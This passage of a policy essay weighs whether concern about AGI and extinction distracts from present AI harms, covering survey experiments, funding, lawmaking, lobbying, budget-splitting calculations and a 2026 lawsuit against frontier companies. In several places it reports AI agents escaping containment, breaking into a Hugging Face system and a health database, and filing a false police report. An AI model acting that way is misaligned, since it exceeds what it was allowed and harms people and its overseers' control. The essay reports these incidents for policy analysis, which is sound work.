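| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
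| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none were true, about three would fall below 0.05 by chance, so the researchers adjusted the P values to make the test stricter.

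The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Most ratings of immediate harm also rose slightly, and in the first study the rise was clear. They should have fallen if talk of extinction distracted people from immediate harms. Whatever they had read, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

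One result favours the distraction argument. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale, with an adjusted P value just above the usual threshold for significance. The third study found no such drop. Its estimates rest on more answers because it was larger and each person rated every statement, rather than one chosen at random as in the earlier two studies. The drop may well have been due to chance, but the experiments don't rule out a small effect.

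According to the University of Zurich, Hoes said only that talking about distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less alert to current ones. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* is less careful, citing the study as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

The study can't show that, because it measured only what people thought immediately after reading a few headlines. Participants could rate every danger ten out of ten, but editors, legislators and foundations have limited space, time and money, so they have to choose among dangers. The experiment also added headlines about extinction without removing any others, whereas in a newspaper a story about extinction may replace one about fraud. And the five headlines participants read in 2024 were far less exposure than the weeks of coverage that followed Coxon's resignation.

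### What happens in newsrooms

Even a full count of news stories might not settle whether debate about AGI distracts from present harms. Suppose a newspaper runs 10 stories about AI a month, all of them about present harms. Then a researcher resigns with a warning about extinction, and the paper starts running 20 a month, 8 of them about extinction. Stories about present harms have risen from 10 to 12, but their share of the coverage has fallen from 100% to 60%. People could reasonably cite the smaller share as evidence of distraction or the larger number as evidence against it.

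Nobody has good figures of this kind for the autumn of 2026, so the evidence is what individuals noticed. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks the constant focus on the end of the world has made matters worse, although in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) he also valued Coxon's account for revealing what people inside the companies think. Ball was more troubled by how poorly journalists questioned the warnings, since no one seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at 10%.

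*Big AI to humanity* (Butterick, 2026) gives a small example on the other side. Butterick is a lawyer who represents writers and artists suing AI companies over copyright. He reports that journalists asked him one week about a government filing in a copyright case, and the next week about whether AI companies had committed "crimes against humanity". Those journalists, at least, were covering both subjects. He also counted 142 American lawsuits over the use of copyrighted work to train AI, so the fear of extinction hasn't stopped people from suing.

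Fear of extinction can also lead people to ask questions about the present. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* asks why anyone lets "ruthless private companies" have so much power over the future, whether or not AI threatens extinction. Gebru and colleagues made the same complaint about concentrated power in 2023, citing it as one of the problems the pause letter ignored.

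### Money

Some groups that work on AI's present harms found it easier to raise money after the spring of 2023, which is evidence against the claim that concern about extinction drained their funding. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years (about $443,000 a year), up from a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years ($114,000 a year). The foundation's support for Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, though they didn't give a timetable.

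These figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding, but not much else. Foundations often decide on grants months in advance, two organisations may not be typical, and the foundations might have given even more if nobody had been talking about extinction.

James O'Sullivan, the lecturer who criticised belief in AGI's inevitability, thinks money has moved the other way. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay for Noema magazine, he argues that philanthropists in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible by careful calculation, have paid for a great deal of research on AI safety, and that young researchers follow the money and prestige. This could reduce work on AI's present harms, since a researcher who spends five years on superintelligence can't spend those years on hiring software. But O'Sullivan doesn't show that these donors would otherwise have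 paid for work on those harms, and many of them might have spent the money on malaria or pandemics.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, note that the two sides disagree about whether an imbalance in resources exists. No good running total exists of what the world spends on each kind of work, and compiling one would be difficult because a project on deceptive AI or on hacking could count as either.

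### Lawmakers' time

O'Sullivan's main claim about policy is that political energy now "clusters around future, speculative systems". He gives three examples.

The first example is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. O'Sullivan says it mentioned civil rights, labour and discrimination but put its strongest duties on companies training very large models. This describes the duties fairly, though the order also dealt with fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. The order is a poor example of a lasting shift because President Trump later revoked it.

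The British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became part of the AI Security Institute, is a better example. O'Sullivan says its remit centres on extreme, hypothetical risks, and Mulgan agrees that the institute deals with only a tiny fraction of the dangers. Britain's AI summit in November 2023 had a similar emphasis. Of its four roundtables about risks, three covered subjects connected to existential risk and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. That is a good reason only if those bodies and governments then dealt with these problems.

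But research on extreme risks doesn't always stay hypothetical. The institute's tests of how well AI can break into computer networks would have looked speculative in 2023. By autumn 2026, British officials were using them to help warn companies about a kind of crime that was already spreading.

O'Sullivan's third example, the EU's AI Act, is the weakest. He concedes that the Act tries to regulate present harms and objects only that it devotes a section to risks from general models. When the EU postponed many of the Act's duties, officials gave reasons unrelated to AGI.

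Each of the three examples also describes a single point in time, but showing that policy has shifted requires comparing it before and after. The record of legislators is mixed. Between June and November 2023, members of the US Congress from both parties introduced AI bills covering privacy, workers' rights, elections, deepfakes, the labelling of AI content and other issues. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that in Britain, a House of Lords committee said fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, though the committee added that nobody could rule out catastrophe. So at least some politicians knew about the distraction argument and accepted part of it.

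In the second half of 2026, politicians gave superintelligence more public attention than present harms, but they did more to bind companies over present harms. The White House accord on superintelligence was voluntary, and the British government rejected the ban that some MPs wanted. The EU, however, outlawed nudification apps and backed its ban with heavy fines. These cases from three governments are too few to show a trend, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that future risks have taken over lawmaking.

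Introducing a bill takes little effort, so hours of hearings and numbers of staff would be better measures of lawmakers' time, but no good count of either exists. Researchers could sort hearings the way *Worldwide AI ethics*, a review of 200 AI guidelines, sorts documents, by whether they are mainly about current systems, future ones or both. They could then see whether the hours spent on present harms fell after March 2023 or after September 2026.

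### What companies gain from the warnings

Critics who think companies profit from talk of extinction give two main explanations. The first is that such talk is a form of hype. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their work is supremely important and needs enormous investment. On this view, a machine powerful enough to end humanity must also be worth a great deal of money.

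The second explanation is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the officials meant to regulate it. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier in that time. Rules can protect large firms even if officials are honest. If safety audits cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue pays 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $20 million can't pay at all. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) makes a related argument, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives, that decisions made out of fear of superintelligence are leaving AI less transparent and in fewer hands.

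*The AI distraction machine* (Mulgan, 2026) describes the most elaborate strategy, which has seven moves: companies set up harmless ethics centres, talk about existential risk, make AI seem magical, call for regulation in public while lobbying against it in private, place their own people in government, threaten to withdraw investment, and block any institution that might challenge them. Mulgan reports that about 3,500 lobbyists work on AI in Washington, nearly 90 each for Alphabet and Meta, and that the industry spent more than $40 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026.

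These figures show that the industry has a lot of influence, but not that talk of extinction adds to it. Meta fits Mulgan's argument poorly, because it has one of the largest teams of lobbyists and its leaders mostly play the danger down. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, made the distraction argument himself. Swoboda and colleagues mention that he said AI's current problems deserved full attention and that he was sceptical of futuristic predictions.

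The explanations also conflict. Nature's editors thought that talk of extinction weakened the case for regulation, while people who fear regulatory capture think companies use such talk to obtain regulation. Both could be true if a company wants strict rules for its rivals and weak ones for itself, but a critic who accepts both can treat anything the company does as proof. Critics can avoid this by saying in advance which rules a company would support if its warnings were insincere.

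### Scott Alexander's reply

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks all these stories are "clearly false" and gives three reasons in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026).

Experts outside AI companies are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn people about the dangers. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, says he isn't worried, and he runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

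Alexander also points out that some company leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. In October 2013, when he didn't work in technology, Dario Amodei took part in a long discussion of the danger from superintelligence. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he told an interviewer that he hoped organisations building AI could cooperate on safety. Alexander's last reason is that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". This is plausible at least for hype, because a company that tells the public its product might kill everyone gives people a reason to ban it.

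Alexander's evidence is good, but he claims a little too much for it. He says that outside experts are "just as concerned" as company staff, but his survey figures cover one group of mostly academic researchers and don't compare the two. More importantly, a founder's sincerity doesn't determine what the company's lobbyists ask for. Alexander retells a New Yorker story about Page Hedley, whom Amodei hired in 2017 to advise OpenAI on policy. Hedley proposed a coalition of laboratories to prevent an arms race, and remembers Greg Brockman repeatedly asking how the company could raise more money and win. A company can employ people with both attitudes, and those focused on raising money and winning may have more say over its lobbying.

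| Fact | Does a corporate strategy explain it? | Does sincere fear explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei discussed the danger before he worked in technology | No | Yes |
| Researchers risked large sums to leave and speak freely | No | Yes |
| Many academics share the fear | Poorly | Yes |
| Companies keep building what their leaders call dangerous | Yes | Only if they think that someone else would build it or that they are more careful |
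| Companies ask for rules in public and oppose them in private, if Mulgan is right | Yes | Poorly |
| Leaders of Meta and Nvidia reject a slowdown that their rivals support | Not if the whole industry shares one strategy | Yes, if they fear the danger less |

Sincere fear explains the origin of the warnings better than business interest does, though business interest may better explain how companies use them. The idea that the industry invented the danger as a diversion is therefore very probably wrong. Ball moved towards that idea in a later article, calling extinction a story "imposed by the AI industry itself", but it doesn't fit Hinton or the academics in the survey. The milder idea that companies stress distant dangers when it suits them is quite likely true. To find out how much this matters, somebody would have to compare companies' public statements with their lobbying on each bill.

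A warning can also be self-serving and true, so a speaker's motives are a reason to check the claim with someone who has no stake in it. Many of the critics have interests too. Mollick was promoting a new book, and Butterick is a lawyer in eight of the copyright cases. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups have been spreading the claim that AI safety is a corporate influence campaign because they want AI left unregulated. He also accepts that many of the groups warning about AI are well funded.

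### Who gets the blame

Ball also makes a stronger point about responsibility. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, many reports said that the model had "gone rogue". Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and that its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Described this way, the incident is a company's security failure, which regulators know how to deal with. Gebru and colleagues had warned about the same habit of blaming the model in 2023, writing that accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders".

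Both descriptions of the incident can be correct. What the agents did worries people who study loss of control, and OpenAI failed to contain them. OpenAI is responsible for that failure, and it is still worth knowing how the agents behave when they aren't contained. But a public that hears only about rogue machines may not ask who failed to contain them, and this could help a company even if nobody there planned it.

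### Whether any policy depends on the answer

A narrower charge is that arguing about whether people can stop AGI or only absorb it might be a waste of effort, because governments should do the same things either way. This could be true even if talk about AI's dangers in general is useful. Butterick says something similar about stories of machines that escape and kill everyone, which in his view don't "illuminate paths to realistic policy change".

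The charge is easy to test by going through some policies and asking whether the answer would change them.

| Policy | Does it depend on whether people can stop AGI? |
|---|---|
| Banning nudification apps | No |
| Fixing software flaws faster | No |
| Letting outside evaluators into AI companies | Hardly, since they are useful for either purpose |
| Helping workers who lose their jobs | Partly, because a delay would leave more time to arrange it |
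| Registering and tracking AI chips | Partly, since a register has other uses but matters most for a halt |
| Negotiating a treaty with China to cap training | Yes |
| Banning some research on algorithms | Yes |

The criticism that debate about AGI distracts from present harms is right for much of what governments could do this year, but wrong for a few policies that are slow, expensive or intrusive. Some of those policies will work only if they start early.

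Even for these policies, more argument helps only if it could change a decision. Suppose that a chip register costs 1 unit, and is worth 20 if an enforceable halt turns out to be possible and nothing if it doesn't. A government should build the register if it thinks the chance of an enforceable halt is above 5%. If a research ban has the same possible benefit but costs 10 units, the government should support it only if it thinks the chance is above 50%. Two ministers who put the chance at 20% and 40% could argue for months, although they already agree to build the register and reject the ban. Evidence that raised both their estimates to 60% would change the decision about the ban. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests which arguments are worth having. Arguing about whether inspectors could enforce a ten-year limit is much more useful than arguing about whether AGI is inevitable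 in the very long run, which affects almost nothing that a government could decide now.

Critics of the debate also rely on one answer to it, that AI development can be redirected. Gebru and colleagues reject the idea that society must "adapt" to a future that a few privileged people have chosen, and say that the race to build larger models is not "a preordained path". They want regulation to shape what companies build, which is reasonable only if governments can make companies change course. If governments can't, refusing to adapt would leave workers and artists with less protection than they could have had.

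## Choosing between present harms and AGI when resources are limited

Even if talk of AGI doesn't make people less worried about fraud, an agency that can afford ten investigators must decide how many will test frontier models and how many will investigate biased hiring software. Legislators' time and donors' money are also limited. But AGI and present harms compete for resources less than that choice suggests, because some measures help with both, and many help with one without making the other harder to address.

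### Measures that help with both

When an AI agent breaks into a health database, patients need to know that their records are no longer private, and researchers who study loss of control need to know why the agent did it. One incident report can serve both groups. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit against the leading AI companies, alleges that AI agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. It also alleges that OpenAI took days to discover the July attack by hundreds of its agents.

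SB 53, a 2025 California law, already requires frontier developers to report some serious incidents. It focuses on catastrophic dangers, so a developer probably wouldn't have to report a chatbot that encouraged one child to self-harm. Incident reporting helps with both present harms and AGI only if legislators define "incident" broadly enough.

Outside audits have the same limitation. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a Massachusetts Senate proposal that would make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. But getting outsiders into the company is the hard part. Evaluators who already had access to a model could also check whether it is biased or makes sexual images of real people, at fairly little extra cost.

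Liability may be the best example. The families' lawsuits against Character.AI relied on the principle that a company should pay for the harm its product does, and Anthony Aguirre's plan to make AGI developers liable relies on it too. Each court that works out how the principle applies to chatbots makes it a little easier to sue over an AI agent that escapes human control. Liability works less well for the largest harms. According to the complaint, Anthropic told investors in November that a catastrophic AI incident might be too costly for the entire insurance industry to cover.

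### Measures that help with only one

The EU's ban on nudification apps does almost nothing about AGI, but it doesn't hinder safety research or a treaty either. One provision of SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased models from theft. That matters a great deal if a stolen model could speed up a rival's work on AGI, but it hardly helps a job applicant wrongly rejected by hiring software.

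Such measures still take up officials' time, but neither undoes the other's work, so a government with enough staff can simply adopt both.

### Limits on open-weight models

People who worry about AGI have strong reasons to restrict open-weight models. Nobody can recall the weights once they are released, anyone with some skill can remove the safeguards, and a slowdown among the leading companies achieves less if everyone else can build on a model that is nearly as good.

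Many people who work on present harms want these models to stay available. A university can test one for bias without asking a company's permission. A clinic can run one on its own computers, so patients' records never leave the building. If only three or four companies could offer capable models, that would add to the concentration of power that Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their colleagues criticized in 2023.

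People focused on present harms and people focused on AGI don't always disagree about limiting open-weight models. Some nudification sites and hackers use these models, so someone they have harmed could want limits without caring about AGI at all.

In a 2024 paper on the societal impact of open models, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and their colleagues argued that people should count only marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with closed models and ordinary tools. By that standard, restricting a model that is no better at hacking than the ones already online achieves little, and limits make more sense for models with new abilities.

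The EU's AI Act roughly follows this approach. It exempts open models from some paperwork unless they are general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Most of the models that clinics and universities run were trained with far less. The threshold will become less accurate as algorithms improve, so a limit based on tested abilities would be better. For instance, a developer might have to wait six months before publishing a model that can break into a well-defended network.

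That would still burden researchers, who would have to ask the company for access during those months. The benefit is less certain, because an American limit would achieve little if Chinese developers kept publishing equally capable models.

### Trading state laws for federal rules

American AI companies generally prefer one national law to dozens of state ones. Members of Congress who want rules for frontier AI can therefore offer them pre-emption, in which the federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. States have often acted on present harms before Congress, so a broad override could remove protections people already have. A proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws would have done this without adding any federal safety rules, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it in 2025.

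Anthropic proposed a narrower trade in a draft bill that Politico published on October 16, 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the bill would override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting but leave child-safety and civil-rights laws alone. In return, independent evaluators would check the leading developers and report any imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

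The department could then ask a federal court to block a model, but only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Both would override much the same state laws, but Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found that Anthropic's version asked for less in exchange:

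- **Evaluators.** They could certify themselves, and the companies could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
- **Blocking a model.** The court would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft doesn't tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.
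- **Later changes.** The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so stronger rules would need another act of Congress.

Hashim also thought the draft's rules on company security, containment failures and the automation of AI research were better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

The laws that Hashim says the draft would override, SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all concern frontier AI, so people who fear AGI could lose more than they gain from this trade. A family suing over a chatbot would keep most of its protection under state law, though it might lose the use of some incident reports.

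State laws on frontier AI also protect people outside the states that pass them. A company usually trains one model for the whole country, so California's rules on training already protect people in Texas. A state law on hiring software mainly protects that state's applicants, and a good national law would extend that protection to everyone else. Pre-empting state laws with a national law that is at least as strict is therefore more worthwhile for rules about how people use AI than for rules about how companies build it.

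An Anthropic spokesperson called the draft's contents "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026). After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the company would revise the wording on pre-emption and that the draft left out some things it wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that offering such a text as a template was still a very bad sign. The objection is fair, because legislators who treat a company's own proposal as the strictest option will probably settle for something weaker.

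Amodei has since asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed. That would remove most of the conflict, but also the main benefit a federal law offered other companies. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the reception of his proposals outside Anthropic as chilly, and losing that benefit may be one reason.

### Size, tractability and neglectedness

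When two measures do compete for resources, people can compare the problems they address by size, tractability and neglectedness. Size is how much good solving the whole problem would do. Tractability is the share of the problem that doubling the effort would solve. Neglectedness is how little effort already goes into the problem, which determines how much difference an extra million dollars makes. Multiplying the three gives the good that the extra million would do.

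| | A present harm | Risk from AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Size, in units of good | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Tractability | 10% | 2% |
| Current spending | $100 million | $200 million |
| Increase from an extra $1 million | 1% | 0.5% |
| Good done by the extra $1 million | 1 | 2 |

The AGI problem is 20 times as large, but the extra million does only twice as much good there, because the problem is harder and already gets more money. The size of 20,000 could represent a 10% chance of a disaster ten times that bad. If doubling the effort would solve only 0.5% of the AGI problem instead of 2%, the million would do more good against the present harm. Nobody knows how tractable AGI safety work is nearly that precisely, so people who agree about the size of the danger can still reasonably disagree about where the money should go.

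### Splitting a budget

Even if work on AGI does twice as much good, it shouldn't necessarily get all the money. The first few inspectors usually take the clearest cases, and later ones achieve less. A simple way to represent this is to say that the good done grows with the square root of spending, so that four times the money does twice the good. If x units out of 100 go to AGI, the total good is:

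a√x + b√(100 − x)

Here a and b are the weights of AGI work and present harms. The total is highest when moving a unit in either direction would gain nothing, which happens when a/√x = b/√(100 − x). Solving for x gives 100a² / (a² + b²). If AGI work gets twice the weight (a = 2 and b = 1), the best split is 80 units for AGI work and 20 for present harms.

| Units for AGI | Units for present harms | Total good |
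|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 20.0 |
| 80 | 20 | 22.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 21.2 |
| 0 | 100 | 10.0 |

A somewhat wrong split loses little of the good the money could do. Dividing it equally between present harms and AGI loses about 5%, while spending it all on AGI loses about 11%.

The formula applies to everyone's spending combined, so the best use of one donor's next unit depends on what others have already spent. If 90% of current spending goes to AGI and 10% to present harms, the next unit does about 50% more good against present harms, even though AGI has twice the weight. If the split is even, the next unit does twice as much good on AGI. The choice therefore depends on how much the world spends on each, and nobody has a good total.

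The example doesn't hold if a programme achieves nothing below a certain size. An inspectorate may need a laboratory, lawyers and legal powers before it can bring its first case. If work on present harms needs at least 30 units to achieve anything, giving it 20 wastes them, and the best split becomes 70 for AGI and 30 for present harms. If the minimum is above 64 units, it is best to spend everything on AGI. A minimum for AGI work could also force an all-or-nothing choice, since a treaty with too few inspectors may be no better than no treaty.

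The square root is also only a guess about how fast returns diminish. If they diminish more slowly, so that the good done grows with spending to the power of 0.8, the best split is about 97 to 3. And the formula assumes that each unit of spending helps with only one problem. Incident reports and well-designed audits help with both, which is a reason to fund them first.

The weights a and b depend on values as well as facts, so two people could agree on every probability and still choose different weights. Bristow and colleagues observe that people who work on the control of AI mostly want to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while those who work on present harms tend to prioritize people who are already disadvantaged.

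### Doubt about dates and probabilities

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive affect the weights because safety work done now is worth more if the danger is close. Suppose quick safety projects have a weight of 4 if AGI arrives within five years. If it arrives later, their weight is 1, because other people would have time to do the same work. The weight of present harms is 1 in both cases.

| Chance of AGI within five years | Average weight of AGI work | Best split |
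|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 63 to 37 |
| 33% | 2.0 | 80 to 20 |
| 60% | 2.8 | 89 to 11 |

People with very different forecasts would therefore disagree about the split, but all of them would give some resources to both present harms and AGI. Slow projects, by contrast, become less valuable the sooner AGI is expected. For example, a treaty that takes ten years to negotiate is worth less if AGI is due in two.

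Doubt about whether AGI is dangerous at all works similarly. Suppose the weight of AGI work is equally likely to be 4 or 0. The best split between AGI and present harms is 94 to 6 if the weight is 4, and 0 to 100 if it is 0. When the weight is unknown, the best split depends on its average, which is 2, so it is still 80 to 20. Averaging the two splits would wrongly give AGI only 47 units. There is a 50% chance that the 80 units are wasted. Finding out the truth before spending anything would raise the expected good from 22.4 to 25.6, so better evidence about the danger would be worth spending some resources on, even to someone who cares mainly about present harms.

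Very large dangers can dominate this kind of calculation. With a weight of 100, AGI would get all but a hundredth of a unit, and a large enough imagined disaster could justify that weight however unlikely it was. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Price answers that practical decisions have to rely on expert judgement, and that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". This answers the objection to taking AGI seriously at all, but it doesn't justify giving AGI the whole budget. Tractability matters too, because money buys little safety if researchers don't know how to use it.

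### Attempts to reconcile the two camps

Several researchers have argued that it is partly a mistake to treat present harms and AGI as a choice. In a short 2019 paper on bridging near-term and long-term concerns about AI, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge argued that choices people make now can heavily constrain the ones they face later. If governments get used to letting companies deploy systems that nobody can inspect, they may find it hard to demand inspections once the systems are much more powerful.

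The argument shows that early decisions matter, but it doesn't show which ones matter most. An office that learns to check hiring software won't necessarily know how to check an agent that hides what it is doing. The argument also gives people who fear AGI a reason to start working on its risks early, so they and people focused on present harms can both accept it and still disagree about how to divide the budget.

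Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggested in 2021 that the two camps could cooperate without settling their differences. They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same policy for different reasons. For example, one person may support outside audits to catch discrimination and another to catch deception. Bristow and colleagues find that both camps worry about competitive pressure and weak accountability, and that they already support many of the same policy proposals.

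Such agreements are easiest to keep while they are vague. Once the law passes, someone has to decide what the auditors will test, and there are still only ten investigators. Some people in each camp would also refuse to cooperate at all. According to Bristow and colleagues, some critics trace the fear of AI takeover to an ideology they consider corrupt, and would presumably distrust any policy its followers helped write. Some on the other side think that dealing only with algorithmic harms is like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

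In a 2023 paper on resolving the battle between short-term and long-term risks, Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher wanted people to separate discussion of how likely and serious a particular risk is from discussion of the politics of risk, including who gains from drawing attention to it. They warned that if the camps kept fighting, society might manage neither kind of risk. Their advice about how to argue is good, but people would still disagree about probabilities, as they accept, and would still have to divide the money.

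### Sudden and accumulating risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions whether present harms and existential risk are separate subjects. She distinguishes decisive existential risks, such as a sudden takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence, from accumulative ones. In the accumulative case, manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and economic disruption gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

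An invented example shows how this could happen without anyone noticing. Suppose a society collapses once it accumulates 20 units of damage. AI adds 5 units a year, and courts, journalists and security teams repair 4. Each year looks much like the last, but the society collapses after 20 years. Cutting the yearly damage from AI by a tenth would double that time to 40 years, and cutting it by a fifth would prevent the collapse.

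Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, describe some ways that existing AI could contribute to existential risk. They use "risk factor" to mean something that may not itself be a catastrophe but makes one more likely or leaves people less able to respond. A war between great powers is the standard example. The belief that countries are in an AI arms race could discourage cooperation and make such a war more likely. Technology companies may also become too powerful for governments to regulate easily. In 2021, during a dispute over a proposed Australian law, Facebook restricted news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country.

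These are plausible routes, but nobody has shown how much they add to the risk. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen don't estimate the net effect, and they accept that AI could also help people deal with existential dangers. Societies have recovered from world wars, so damage doesn't always accumulate. The idea could also be stretched until every harm counts as existential, since people can construct a path from almost any harm to a collapse.

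If Kasirzadeh is right, the main consequence is that present harms should be prioritized differently. Fake nude images can devastate the people in them but probably do little to make a country collapse, whereas attacks on power grids or the loss of trustworthy news could contribute a lot to a collapse. Someone who cares only about existential risk would then have a reason to work on those last two problems, though a weaker one if AGI is two years away than if it is thirty.

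### The lawsuit against the frontier companies

On November 12, 2026, four groups with quite different concerns jointly sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a San Francisco court. The plaintiffs were Public Citizen, a long-established consumer group; the Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online; the Alliance for Secure AI, which warns about advanced AI; and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. They sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which consumer groups often use against unlawful or unfair business practices.

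The nonprofits want the judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI from independently directing research into such systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the nonprofits call five practices unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of AGI or superintelligence. No court had ruled by November 13, and none of the companies had filed a response.

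In their complaint, the nonprofits use present harms to argue for a remedy aimed mostly at future ones. They cite the break-ins of 2026 as evidence that the companies already can't control their systems, and the executives' warnings as evidence that the companies know it. For instance, they quote Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly". They also accuse the industry of treating developing unsafe products as "inevitable".

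This is close to what Stix and Maas had in mind. A child-safety group and a group worried about superintelligence can support the same court order for different reasons. But the order would do much more about superintelligence than about child safety, because freezing new models would leave today's chatbots and image generators on sale, and most of the harm they do would continue.

The case also contains some evidence that the priorities compete. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of advancing AI. They had a legal reason to say so. Private plaintiffs under this law must show that they have lost money or property, and California's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organisation can do this by showing what it spent responding to the practice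 it objects to. The claim may still be true, and if so, the companies' race has taken resources from other consumer and child-safety work, whether or not the public debate about AGI has done the same.

The nonprofits may well lose. A judge could accept everything in the complaint about the break-ins and still doubt that a state consumer law allows one court to halt a national industry. Congress could also end the case before a verdict. Anthropic's October draft would have stopped state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. If it had been law, the nonprofits would probably have had to ask the Commerce Department to act instead.
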